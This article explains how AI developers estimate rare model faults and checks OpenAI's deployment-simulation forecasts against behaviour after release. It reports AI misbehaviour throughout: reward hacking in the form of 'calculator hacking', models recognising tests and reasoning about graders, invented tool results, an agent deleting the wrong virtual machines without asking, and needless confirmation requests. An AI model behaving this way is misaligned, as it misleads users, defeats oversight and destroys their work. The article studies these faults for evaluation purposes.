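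These estimates were about as accurate as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times as many replies. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it on an unreleased model, but outsiders could not unless the developer let them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged. They look at partly written replies and use more computation on those that seem likely to lead to the behaviour.

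Kim and colleagues reduce the number of runs a test needs by looking for patterns in the failures. They took school mathematics problems and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about coloured balls, 82 percent of the failures by one of OpenAI's smaller models occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By testing the values that often led to failures more heavily, then correcting for the uneven sampling, the researchers needed up to 156 times fewer runs than with random sampling. They could also distinguish between models that seem equally good on ordinary tests, such as two that failed on 0.025 and 0.061 percent of one problem's versions.

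Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can produce any number of versions of a problem and check every answer. It would be harder to produce 100,000 versions of a conversation about a divorce and decide which replies were failures. But if failures in other subjects also cluster, a few hundred well-chosen questions could reveal more than a much larger random sample. A test can also miss a cluster, as a mathematics test that left out the fraction 2/7 would have missed most of that model's failures on the problem.

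A developer may also want examples of a rare fault, to see what form it takes. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether existing methods can produce realistic examples. They had a very small model answer 20 prompts 50 million times each, and searched the billion replies for seven features, such as swearing or Chinese characters. They could then compare each method's examples with genuine ones, for behaviours that occurred between once in 10 replies and once in 100,000.

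None of the methods reliably produced examples like the genuine ones with little computing power. Instructing the model to show the behaviour took little computing power, but adding more did not make the examples resemble genuine ones. Training the model on genuine examples eventually worked better, but only after about a million runs, because the researchers first had to find the examples. Altering the model's internal calculations, as Angell and colleagues do, failed for some behaviours, depending more on the kind of behaviour than on how rare it was. Xun and colleagues used short replies and features that a computer can find by matching text, so more complicated faults would probably be harder still.

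Outsiders can estimate some rare behaviours without access to a model's weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make a model produce far too much text. They used a small model to help generate short strings of tokens, then repeatedly varied the ones that drew the longest replies. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on its highest reasoning setting, would produce at least 20,000 tokens for 1.3 percent of such strings. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high setting, was 0.03 percent.

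The strings were not typical of what people type, and the estimates for some models changed by as much as a hundredfold when the researchers used a different small model to generate the strings. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the percentages are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

### Abilities that the test does not bring out

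The 3/*N* rule applies only to the prompt and tools that the testers used. If a model fails all 10,000 attempts at a task, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 3 in 10,000, but with a better prompt it might succeed most of the time. The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs in a test and how it can perform with the best prompts, tools and further training.

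A limited test greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, could do. The test, CyberSecEval 2, measured how well the model could exploit buffer overflows, which are common programming errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. The model exploited 5 percent of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds back results. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), the model then exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Repeating the original test would only have measured the 5 percent more precisely.

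Step-by-step prompting had revealed a similar gap in GPT-3. Further training can also bring out more of a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart cite research in which such improvements let models match much larger ones.

They conclude that a test can show a model's minimum level of ability but never its maximum. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, but readers can accept the argument without sharing the institute's views. The argument can be taken too far, though, because a failure after months of work by skilled people with good tools is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon, even if neither is proof.

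Barnett and Thiergart also concede that testers may not need to find everything a model can do. To judge whether criminals could misuse it, testers only need to get more out of it than the criminals would. Similarly, if a developer's staff explore the model more effectively than any of its users, the harmless abilities that users discover will not surprise the developer. The staff can retrain the model and remove its restrictions, but millions of users have far more time and many more interests.

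### Kinds of input that nobody tests

Even a large test can be very misleading if its conversations differ from real ones. Suppose that 1 percent of real conversations last more than an hour, and that a fault occurs in 5 percent of those but never in shorter ones, so that it affects 1 conversation in 2,000 overall. A company that tests a million short conversations will never see the fault, and might conclude from the 3/*N* rule that its rate is below 3 in a million, when the true rate is more than 160 times that. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had a similar fault, which appeared mainly in long chats.

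Several of the statistical studies have this limitation too. Angell and colleagues tested only exchanges of one question and one reply, and only models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. They suggest extending their method to longer exchanges by having another model play the user, but the result would depend on how closely that model resembled real users.

A developer can reduce the problem by testing on past users' conversations, as in deployment simulation. But those conversations don't include uses that emerge later. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so even realistic questions might not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

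Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists assumptions that a developer makes when it treats a clean test result as evidence of safety. One is that the testers have considered every way the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails a simplified task would also fail the real one, which may be false if the real task has an easier solution the testers overlooked. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions. Most developers would struggle to defend the first assumption, but they could at least state which languages, conversation lengths and user groups their tests covered.

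### Graders that miss a new fault

Developers also have to check whether each reply contains a fault. People cannot read a million replies, so developers usually use another language model to check them. Angell and colleagues did the same, and they list the model's mistakes as a limitation of their results.

Even a small grading error rate matters a lot when the fault is rare. Suppose 10 replies in a million contain a fault and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Someone will have to read through about 1,000 false alarms to find the 10 real cases, or the developer will overestimate the fault rate about a hundredfold. Making the grader flag fewer replies may also make it miss real cases.

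A grader can also be accurate at its own task and still miss a different kind of fault. The model that DeepMind used in 2022 to detect offensive remarks would not have flagged a reply that politely praised a terrible business plan. Testing more replies of this kind would not have helped, because the model would have passed them all. The Good-Turing estimate would also miss this fault, because it relies on the number of fault types seen once, and a fault that the grader marks as normal is never counted.

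Developers can ask a grader to report anything odd rather than check for a fixed list of faults. This may catch a hostile outburst, but not a habit like GPT-5.1's mentions of goblins, which became clear only from word counts. A developer that keeps its test replies can search them when someone thinks of a new fault.

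## How well do developers' predictions match what happens after release?

Tests cover only part of what users will do, so a developer has to infer from the results how a model will behave after release. Developers can check these inferences by writing them down in advance and comparing them with the outcome. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposes a formal version called a prediction evaluation. The developer sees a model's results on one set of tests, predicts its results on a second set that the developer has not run, and is scored on the predictions.

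In Chan's example, a regulator writes the second set of tasks, which should resemble the first without repeating it. If the first set included requests for help with certain chemical weapons, the second could include requests about others. The regulator describes the second set to the developer in detail, and the developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer is right only about half the time, it has done no better than random guessing, and the regulator could then demand more tests or block the release.

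Chan suggests comparing the developer's score with that of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. Because underestimates of a model's abilities are more dangerous than overestimates, a regulator might want to penalise them more, but developers could then avoid the penalty by always guessing high. Chan raises two doubts about scoring predictions at all. A developer that is unsure of its results could run more tests without predicting anything. And if nobody can predict test results well, the scores will not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one.

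A developer could also do well on Chan's evaluation and still be wrong about how its model behaves with users, because the second set consists of tests too. OpenAI has since tried to forecast what happens in real conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers, applies deployment simulation to four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

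1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. The researchers fix the instructions for a grader and have it count each fault on the list. The share of replies with a fault becomes the forecast.
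5. After the release, the same grader counts the same faults in real conversations with the new model.

For example, if a user complained to GPT-5.2 about a wrong train time, the researchers would delete GPT-5.2's response and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The grader would then check whether GPT-5.4 had claimed to look up a timetable without doing so. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 misstated or invented the results of using a tool in about 198 of every 100,000 replies, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast.

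The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. They tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job.

Only the predictions for GPT-5.4 were strictly forecasts, because the researchers applied the method to the older models after their release. They registered a first set of predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered a second set on 20 April, more than six weeks after the release, and first looked at the outcomes the next day. According to the study, the first registration came before the release, but the dates it gives for its measurements imply that GPT-5.4 came out on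 5 March. A difference in time zones could explain this, and it hardly matters, because the conversations used to check the forecasts began on 12 March.

### What the forecasts got right

OpenAI already had a test for predicting which faults were likely to become more common, made up of real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. The researchers could compare this test with the simulation for nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. Of the 13 cases where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the right direction in 12 (92 percent) and the older test in 7 (54 percent). Across all 20 kinds of fault, the simulation gave the right direction for 84 percent of changes this large.

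The gap between the methods is partly due to how extremist replies were scored. The older test found none from any of the models, so it could not show a change, and the researchers counted that as a miss in all three releases. Without those cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10. The simulation's advantage also shrinks if small changes count, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16.

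The researchers also compared predicted and real rates for 20 faults in each of three models, or 60 cases in all. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a line. According to OpenAI's post about the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a forecast with that error would have been about 7 or 15 in 100,000 when the real rate was 10 in 100,000.

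Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so predictions can correlate highly with the actual rates if the forecaster simply knows which faults are common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a guess that the rates would not change from GPT-5.2.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as numbers of replies per 100,000.

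| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

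The first three forecasts would have been useful to OpenAI. Someone who expected GPT-5.4 to behave like GPT-5.2 would have missed a threefold increase in false claims about tools, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. The last three forecasts were less accurate than assuming no change. The error on emotional dependence is particularly unfortunate, since OpenAI had been criticised the year before for its handling of vulnerable users.

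### Comparison with a guess of no change

Before they saw the outcomes, the researchers had committed themselves to the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming the old model's rates. They scored each prediction with a formula that measures how surprising the outcome would be if the prediction were right:

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Here *p* is the predicted rate, *N* the number of replies checked and *K* the number with the fault. A lower score is better. The simulation scored lower than the guess of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average over all 20 was slightly worse.

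The researchers then asked how often chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to the simulation. If the two methods were equally good, each category could just as easily have favoured the other method, so they recalculated the average with the results reversed in every possible combination of categories. About 66 percent of these averages were at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66), so the study does not support the main hypothesis.

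The score gives more weight to common faults, and three of them largely decided the result. The simulation gained most on false claims about tools, but it lost slightly more on invented facts and lost again on the browser fault. Gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancelled out. One more good or bad forecast for a common fault could have changed which method scored better, so the result is not strong evidence against the simulation either.

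Two mistakes in the registered figures also affected the comparisons. Someone entered GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts as 74 instead of 268, which made the guess of no change look much worse. A calculation error made the older test look worse too. The researchers corrected both mistakes after seeing the outcomes, although this weakened their case. The simulation still outperformed the older test (p = 0.047), but they do not treat that as confirmation because the corrections came so late. The simulation had no clear advantage over either method in the first set of forecasts, from March.

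OpenAI's post about the study emphasises changes of at least a factor of 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate than a guess of no change in 8 of 11 categories. For smaller changes, it was more accurate in only 3 of 9. It makes sense to care more about large changes, but selecting them afterwards puts the guess of no change at a disadvantage, because it is then certain to be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change that much. The Decoder's news report on the study, *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, gives the 92 percent figure but does not mention that the method failed to beat a guess of no change.

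### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model runs after release. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Since the users' messages were real, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation.

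Most of the largest errors were of this kind. If the simulated conditions had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from what ChatGPT's users get. They say they have since fixed this. If so, later forecasts should have fewer very large errors.

The real rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week during one model's time on ChatGPT than from one model to the next. OpenAI changes a model's standing instructions and other settings after launch, which may explain some of this variation. A forecast that is accurate for the first two weeks could therefore be wrong a month later.

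### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a browser fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model sometimes uses its web search tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what the developer wanted. Users may trust an answer more when ChatGPT appears to have searched the web for it, even though it did not look anything up.

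The fault first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only important new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When GPT-5.1 was already in use, they ran their automated audit on simulated conversations with the model, and the audit detected the fault. OpenAI writes at one point in its post that the method "was able to surface" the fault before release, but the study and another passage in the post make clear that it would have done so if it had been run then.

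This is encouraging, because a tester would be unlikely to think of calculator hacking. The audit could also catch it even if it never appeared in the old conversations, since the audit examines the new model's replies. But the researchers knew what they hoped to find, and the fault was fairly common in GPT-5.1, so one success is weak evidence of how often the audit would catch something rarer.

A developer can know of a fault before release, measure it and still be badly wrong about how common it will be. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had observed calculator hacking, named it and added it to the list of faults to measure. It forecast the fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the rate tripled. The researchers attribute most of the error to the unrealistic simulation.

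After GPT-5.4's release, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of fault. The researchers calculated that they would probably have found any that occurred in at least 1 reply in 35,000. This limit is nearly seven times as high as the 3/*N* rule would give, because they required at least ten examples of a fault and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They also assumed that the audit never misses a fault that occurs ten times or more, and the only evidence they give for this is calculator hacking.

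### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Old conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with a real user. OpenAI has reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, has already influenced the results of tests meant to show whether models behave as intended.

In the first of three measurements with GPT-5.2, the researchers showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or a real user. The copy classed between 98.9 and 100 percent of ordinary test runs as tests, depending on the type of test. It also classed 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations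 it mistook for tests seem to have come from people who were trying out the chatbot or wanted help with their homework.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the researchers also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before it replied. In tests of its honesty and obedience, it wrote that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs. It did so in 0.018 percent of real conversations. The third measure, which they call metagaming, covers any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. It occurred in 62 to 76 percent of those test runs and 0.12 percent of real conversations. On all three measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

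These results are much clearer than the forecasts. They support the use of real conversations even if the predicted rates are sometimes far off, because a bad reply in a simulated conversation is more likely to be what a user would have received. They do not rule out models suspecting a test in ordinary use. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant explained that a model may become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since it last looked, which happens in real work too. The second and third measures would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

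### Simulating the tools that a model uses

Conversations are harder to replay when the model does more than write. A programming assistant may read files, run commands and contact other computers hundreds of times during one task. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat these actions on live systems, because it might delete data or leak confidential information, which is the kind of behaviour the researchers want to predict.

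The researchers instead had a second language model simulate the tools. When the new model tried to open a file or query a database, the second model made up a plausible response. To help it do this, the researchers gave it the tool results from the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers used 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex. They showed another model a real and a simulated version of the last part of a task and asked which was real. Without the four aids, the model chose the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had adjusted the simulation over several rounds to fool this kind of judge, so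 a different judge might find it easier to tell the versions apart. In July 2026, OpenAI repeated the comparison for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge. Sol chose the simulated version 42 percent of the time.

### What old conversations leave out

The main study covered only part of what people do with OpenAI's models. The researchers left out business accounts, programmers who use the API, Codex, OpenAI's own staff, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's "temporary" chats. People may well choose a temporary chat to discuss something private, so the sample could be missing some of the conversations in which a bad reply would do the most harm.

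Conversations with an old model also reflect what users expected of it. A simulation based on conversations from before o3, for example, would probably have contained few requests to work out where a photograph was taken. The researchers acknowledge this problem and found that changes in what users wrote had only modest effects, but all four of their models belonged to one series, and none suddenly changed what people could do with ChatGPT.

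The simulation also stops after one reply. In a real conversation, a flattering answer may encourage the user to say something more extreme, which the model then flatters as well. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in preliminary experiments. That may be true for most of the 20 faults they studied but not for conversations in which a user gradually becomes dependent or deluded.

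The list of 20 omits flattery itself, although the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind. The list does include reinforcing delusions and encouraging emotional dependence, which are more serious but narrower. The researchers also did not look for new abilities or uses, though OpenAI notes that the same method could measure any property of a model's replies. For example, a developer could search simulated replies for tasks that the new model completes and the old one did not.

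OpenAI also ran the study on its own models and used its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. The researchers disclosed their errors and the hypothesis that failed, which makes their account more credible. But the same grader produced both the forecasts and the later counts, so the two could agree and both be wrong. If the grader missed half of the dishonest replies each time, a forecast could match the later count perfectly while the true number was twice as high.

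### A public substitute for private conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat this work with OpenAI's data because users' conversations are private, so the researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to let the collectors publish what they wrote. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply.

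Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have less of a given fault 63.9 percent of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to base a release on. That is still surprisingly accurate, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and mostly very short.

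*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the work to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, so outsiders with this collection might have found the fault themselves. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults that depend most on tools and long tasks as for the rest. People in 2023 were not asking chatbots to do that kind of work.

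Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's reasoning, and that reasoning helps to show whether a false statement was deliberate. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for faults of this kind rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for one of these faults, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

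Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging which replies were misaligned. For the 11 models that could be compared, the ranking was almost the same as one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. They also didn't know how often the other companies' models gave misaligned replies to real users, so they could check the ranking only against another test.

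### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has published such forecasts alongside its models since March 2026. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534 percent of the model's replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The researchers later counted 63. Their revised forecast from April was 37, so the improved simulation was less accurate for this fault. OpenAI used the forecasts in the card mainly to check for large increases in serious faults, and either number would have been close enough for that.

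A month and a half later, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and predicted about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It never properly checked this forecast. By July it had changed the simulation so much that a fair comparison with the real rates was no longer feasible, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company promised to prioritise such checks in future.

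The new card also shows how much the numbers depend on the method. OpenAI predicted 8.6 harassment violations in 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the figure it had published for GPT-5.5. But when it simulated both models with the new version of the method, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement between the two cards must therefore have come from the change in method.

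For ChatGPT, OpenAI expected Sol to produce 40 percent more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40 percent fewer bad replies on mental health. It found no calculator hacking in the simulation and no new kinds of fault. Given the forecast for GPT-5.4, finding no calculator hacking is only weak evidence that it had stopped, though the simulation had improved since then.

OpenAI could check its forecast for programming work before the release because its staff were already using Sol. The simulation had indicated that Sol would more often do things a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real tasks. In one of them, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others and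 started deleting work on those without asking. The forecast and the check were not fully independent, since some of the simulated tasks came from the staff's use of an earlier version of Sol. But OpenAI had observed and measured the fault before public release, and it described the deleted work in the system card.

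## Which records could settle how much was known?

OpenAI could check its predictions against users' real conversations because it had both. Outsiders have neither, so how much they can learn about what a company knew before a release depends on which records the company keeps and which become public.

### Five kinds of evidence

Employees' recollections are the weakest evidence, though they can reveal things that no published document mentions, such as the early argument at OpenAI over Replika. People who know how a story ended tend to remember having expected it, and the details they give change over time, such as how many people tried ChatGPT before its launch. A remark made before the event avoids hindsight but may be too general to help. Barnett and Thiergart quote Altman telling the Financial Times in 2023 that predicting a model's abilities before training it was "a fun guessing game".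 He was talking about models that OpenAI had yet to train, so the remark doesn't show what the company knew about finished ones.

A system card proves that the company knew about the behaviours it describes by the day of publication. Because the company chooses what to include, a behaviour's absence from the card doesn't show whether the company knew about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of recorded incidents with model cards, which are similar but usually shorter documents. The comparison found that developers gave little attention to fraud and manipulation in what they published.

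Dated test logs and internal messages are much better evidence than accounts given after release, because people wrote them before they knew what the public would find. A log entry can prove that the company observed a fault or measured its rate, and messages can show whether the people who approved the launch heard about it. But outsiders usually see such records through a lawsuit or a leak, after somebody has selected them. If 40 employees tried a model and one was alarmed, an injured user's lawyer will quote that employee and the company's lawyer will quote the others. A log can also contain a fault that nobody noticed, because automated tests produce far more replies than people read.

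A prediction that the company sealed before release can't be influenced by hindsight or edited later, but it shows only that someone foresaw the behaviour. Sealing predictions also gives the company a reason to list every behaviour it can think of.

The best evidence would come from outside auditors who could read the complete logs and compare them with what users later reported. They can still err if the company withholds part of the record or if they share its blind spots. Ghanem et al. (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, treat a second reviewer's contribution as its chance of catching what the first missed. An auditor who uses the developer's own model to search for faults may therefore add little. The paper's figures come from a theoretical model, not real audits.

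### A study that could be done

Auditors with this access could measure how much a developer knew about a particular model. They would obtain the log of everything the developer's testers had recorded by the release date. For the six months after release, other researchers would collect the behaviours that outsiders report in news stories, forums, academic papers and incident databases. Judges would then decide which of these behaviours match an entry in the log.

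The judges should not know which matches will count in the developer's favour. Researchers can ensure this by giving them the whole log with the dates removed, including entries made after the release. Once the judges have finished, the researchers restore the dates and count only the matches with entries made before the release. They also separate entries that record an observation from those that only list a possibility.

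Suppose outsiders report 50 behaviours and the developer had already observed 30 of them, or 60 percent. If those 30 account for 9,000 of the 10,000 occurrences in a sample of real conversations, the figure weighted by frequency is 90 percent. The judges could also rate each behaviour's severity. If the 30 known behaviours total 60 points and the 20 unknown ones total 90, the figure weighted by severity is 40 percent. The study should report all three figures, because the company could truthfully advertise just the 90 percent and its critics just the 40.

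Judges also need a rule for what counts as the same behaviour. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) discusses several such rules for faults. The most practical one here treats a fault as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. By that rule, falsely claiming to have sent an email and falsely offering to call a taxi were the same fault in early versions of ChatGPT, if the same few training examples corrected both. The rule does not work for abilities, because nobody fixes them. Judges could instead ask whether changing only the subject of a prompt in the log would bring out the reported ability.

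The closest precedent is a comparison of AI incidents with financial filings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must warn investors of important risks, and Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these warnings had covered the harm that followed. They sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk. In 44.8 percent of 1,901 incidents, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. In half of all the incidents, the company disclosed it neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67 percent of incidents where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in only 2 percent of those that harmed society more broadly, for example by damaging the news media.

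These results depend heavily on how broadly the researchers define a match. The share of incidents that companies never disclosed falls from 50 to 42 percent with seven types of risk instead of 24, and to 26 percent if a warning about any harm from AI counts. The matching seems workable. A language model did most of the sorting, and its results were close to a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. Two coders also checked 94 incidents that the study counted as disclosed and accepted the match in 89.

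The study measures what companies disclosed, not what they knew, and some of them only used AI that others had made. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. The study counted this as a disclosed risk because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk. That warning does not show that anyone at Google had seen Gemini write such a thing. A company may also have known about a risk that it left out of its filings.

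The outsiders' list would have gaps too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that people underreport harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, had received 5,866 submissions by then, and 4,932 of them came from 123 named contributors. A list based on the database would largely reflect what those people notice. It would also leave out harmless abilities, such as playing chess, so the researchers would need other sources for those.

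### Estimating what neither side found

Comparing two lists also gives an estimate of how many behaviours are on neither. In *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Webster and Kemp trace the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Biologists catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch another group. If 60 percent of the new group carry a mark, they probably marked about 60 percent of all the animals.

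Software engineers use the same reasoning to decide when to stop inspecting a program, as *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains. The more the faults found by different inspectors overlap, the fewer probably remain to be found.

Suppose a developer logs 60 behaviours, outsiders find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The log contains 30 of the outsiders' 50, so it probably covers about 60 percent of all behaviours. The total is then

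$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Of the 80 different behaviours on the two lists, only the developer found 30, only outsiders found 20, and both found 30. Multiplying the two numbers that only one side found and dividing by the number both found (30 × 20 ÷ 30) gives an estimate of about 20 behaviours on neither list.

The estimate is imprecise because the lists are so short. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a common correction for small numbers and a formula for the margin of error. Here they produce an estimated total of 99, with a 95 percent interval from about 84 to 115. The number of behaviours on neither list could therefore be from about 4 to 35.

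The calculation assumes that the outsiders are just as likely to find a behaviour whether or not the developer has found it. If both look in the same places, the estimated total is too low. Suppose a model has 200 behaviours, of which 100 appear in short English conversations and 100 only in long conversations or other languages. Both teams test only short English conversations. The developer finds 60 of the first 100, the outsiders find 50, and 30 are on both lists. The formula again gives a total of 100 instead of 200, because neither team had a chance of finding the other 100. The log covers 60 percent of what the outsiders found but only 30 percent of all the model's behaviours.

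Developers and outsiders are quite likely to look for faults in the same places, partly because outsiders read the system card and try what is in it. In *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker said that these systems now reach people in dozens of languages or more, and that internal testing teams probably do not have a fluent speaker of each. If the outsiders' list comes mainly from English-language sources, it will miss many of the faults that internal teams miss.

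Adding more testers does not solve the problem if they all find the same things hard. *HoF-Bench* (2026) had ten language models search for real security flaws that other AI systems had already found. There were 21 flaws that every model found and 11 that none found, nine of them in programs written in C. Comparing the ten models' lists would have given little hint of those 11.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a model has 100 behaviours, and the developer logs 60 but fixes 20 of those before release. Outsiders can then find only the remaining 80. If they find half of these, they have 40, of which 20 are in the log. The formula gives 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 if the researchers leave the fixed behaviours in the log, and the correct 40 × 40 / 20 = 80 if they remove them. The researchers also have to follow a single version of the model, because an update during the six months could add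 new behaviours. The estimate would also be too high if the developer and the outsiders looked for different kinds of behaviour, because their lists would overlap too little. *PROBE* (2026) found a difference of this kind between the bugs that AI programming agents discover and the ones that a program's maintainers fix.

The share of the behaviours that outsiders found which were already in the log comes from a simple count. It does not depend on the true total or on the assumption that the teams search independently.

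Nobody appears to have published such a comparison of a developer's log with outsiders' reports, though researchers have used related methods on language models for other purposes. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) used the biologists' method to score the quality of generated text. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which is closer to the question here, estimated how many mathematical theorems a model could state beyond those it stated in a test. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied the two-team idea to faults in work done with AI. In one class of faults, which included false citations, the tool that produced the work caught almost none and the tool that checked it caught almost all. The formula gives no estimate in such a case, because with no faults on both lists it would divide by zero.

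### Sealing a list before release

A developer may not want to publish everything it suspects about a model, since a list of weaknesses would help people exploit them. It can instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list and reveal the list later. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write another file that produces the same string.

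On release day, the developer would post the fingerprint somewhere it could not alter afterwards. Six months later it would publish the list, and anyone could run the program on it to confirm that it had not changed. The developer should add a long random number to the list before making the fingerprint, because outsiders might otherwise guess the contents of a short list and check their guesses against the fingerprint.

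A public fingerprint would have settled whether OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release or just after. A company could also publish a fingerprint of its whole test log every week. A court or auditor that later obtained the log could check that nobody had edited it, but could not learn from the fingerprint what the testers never wrote down.

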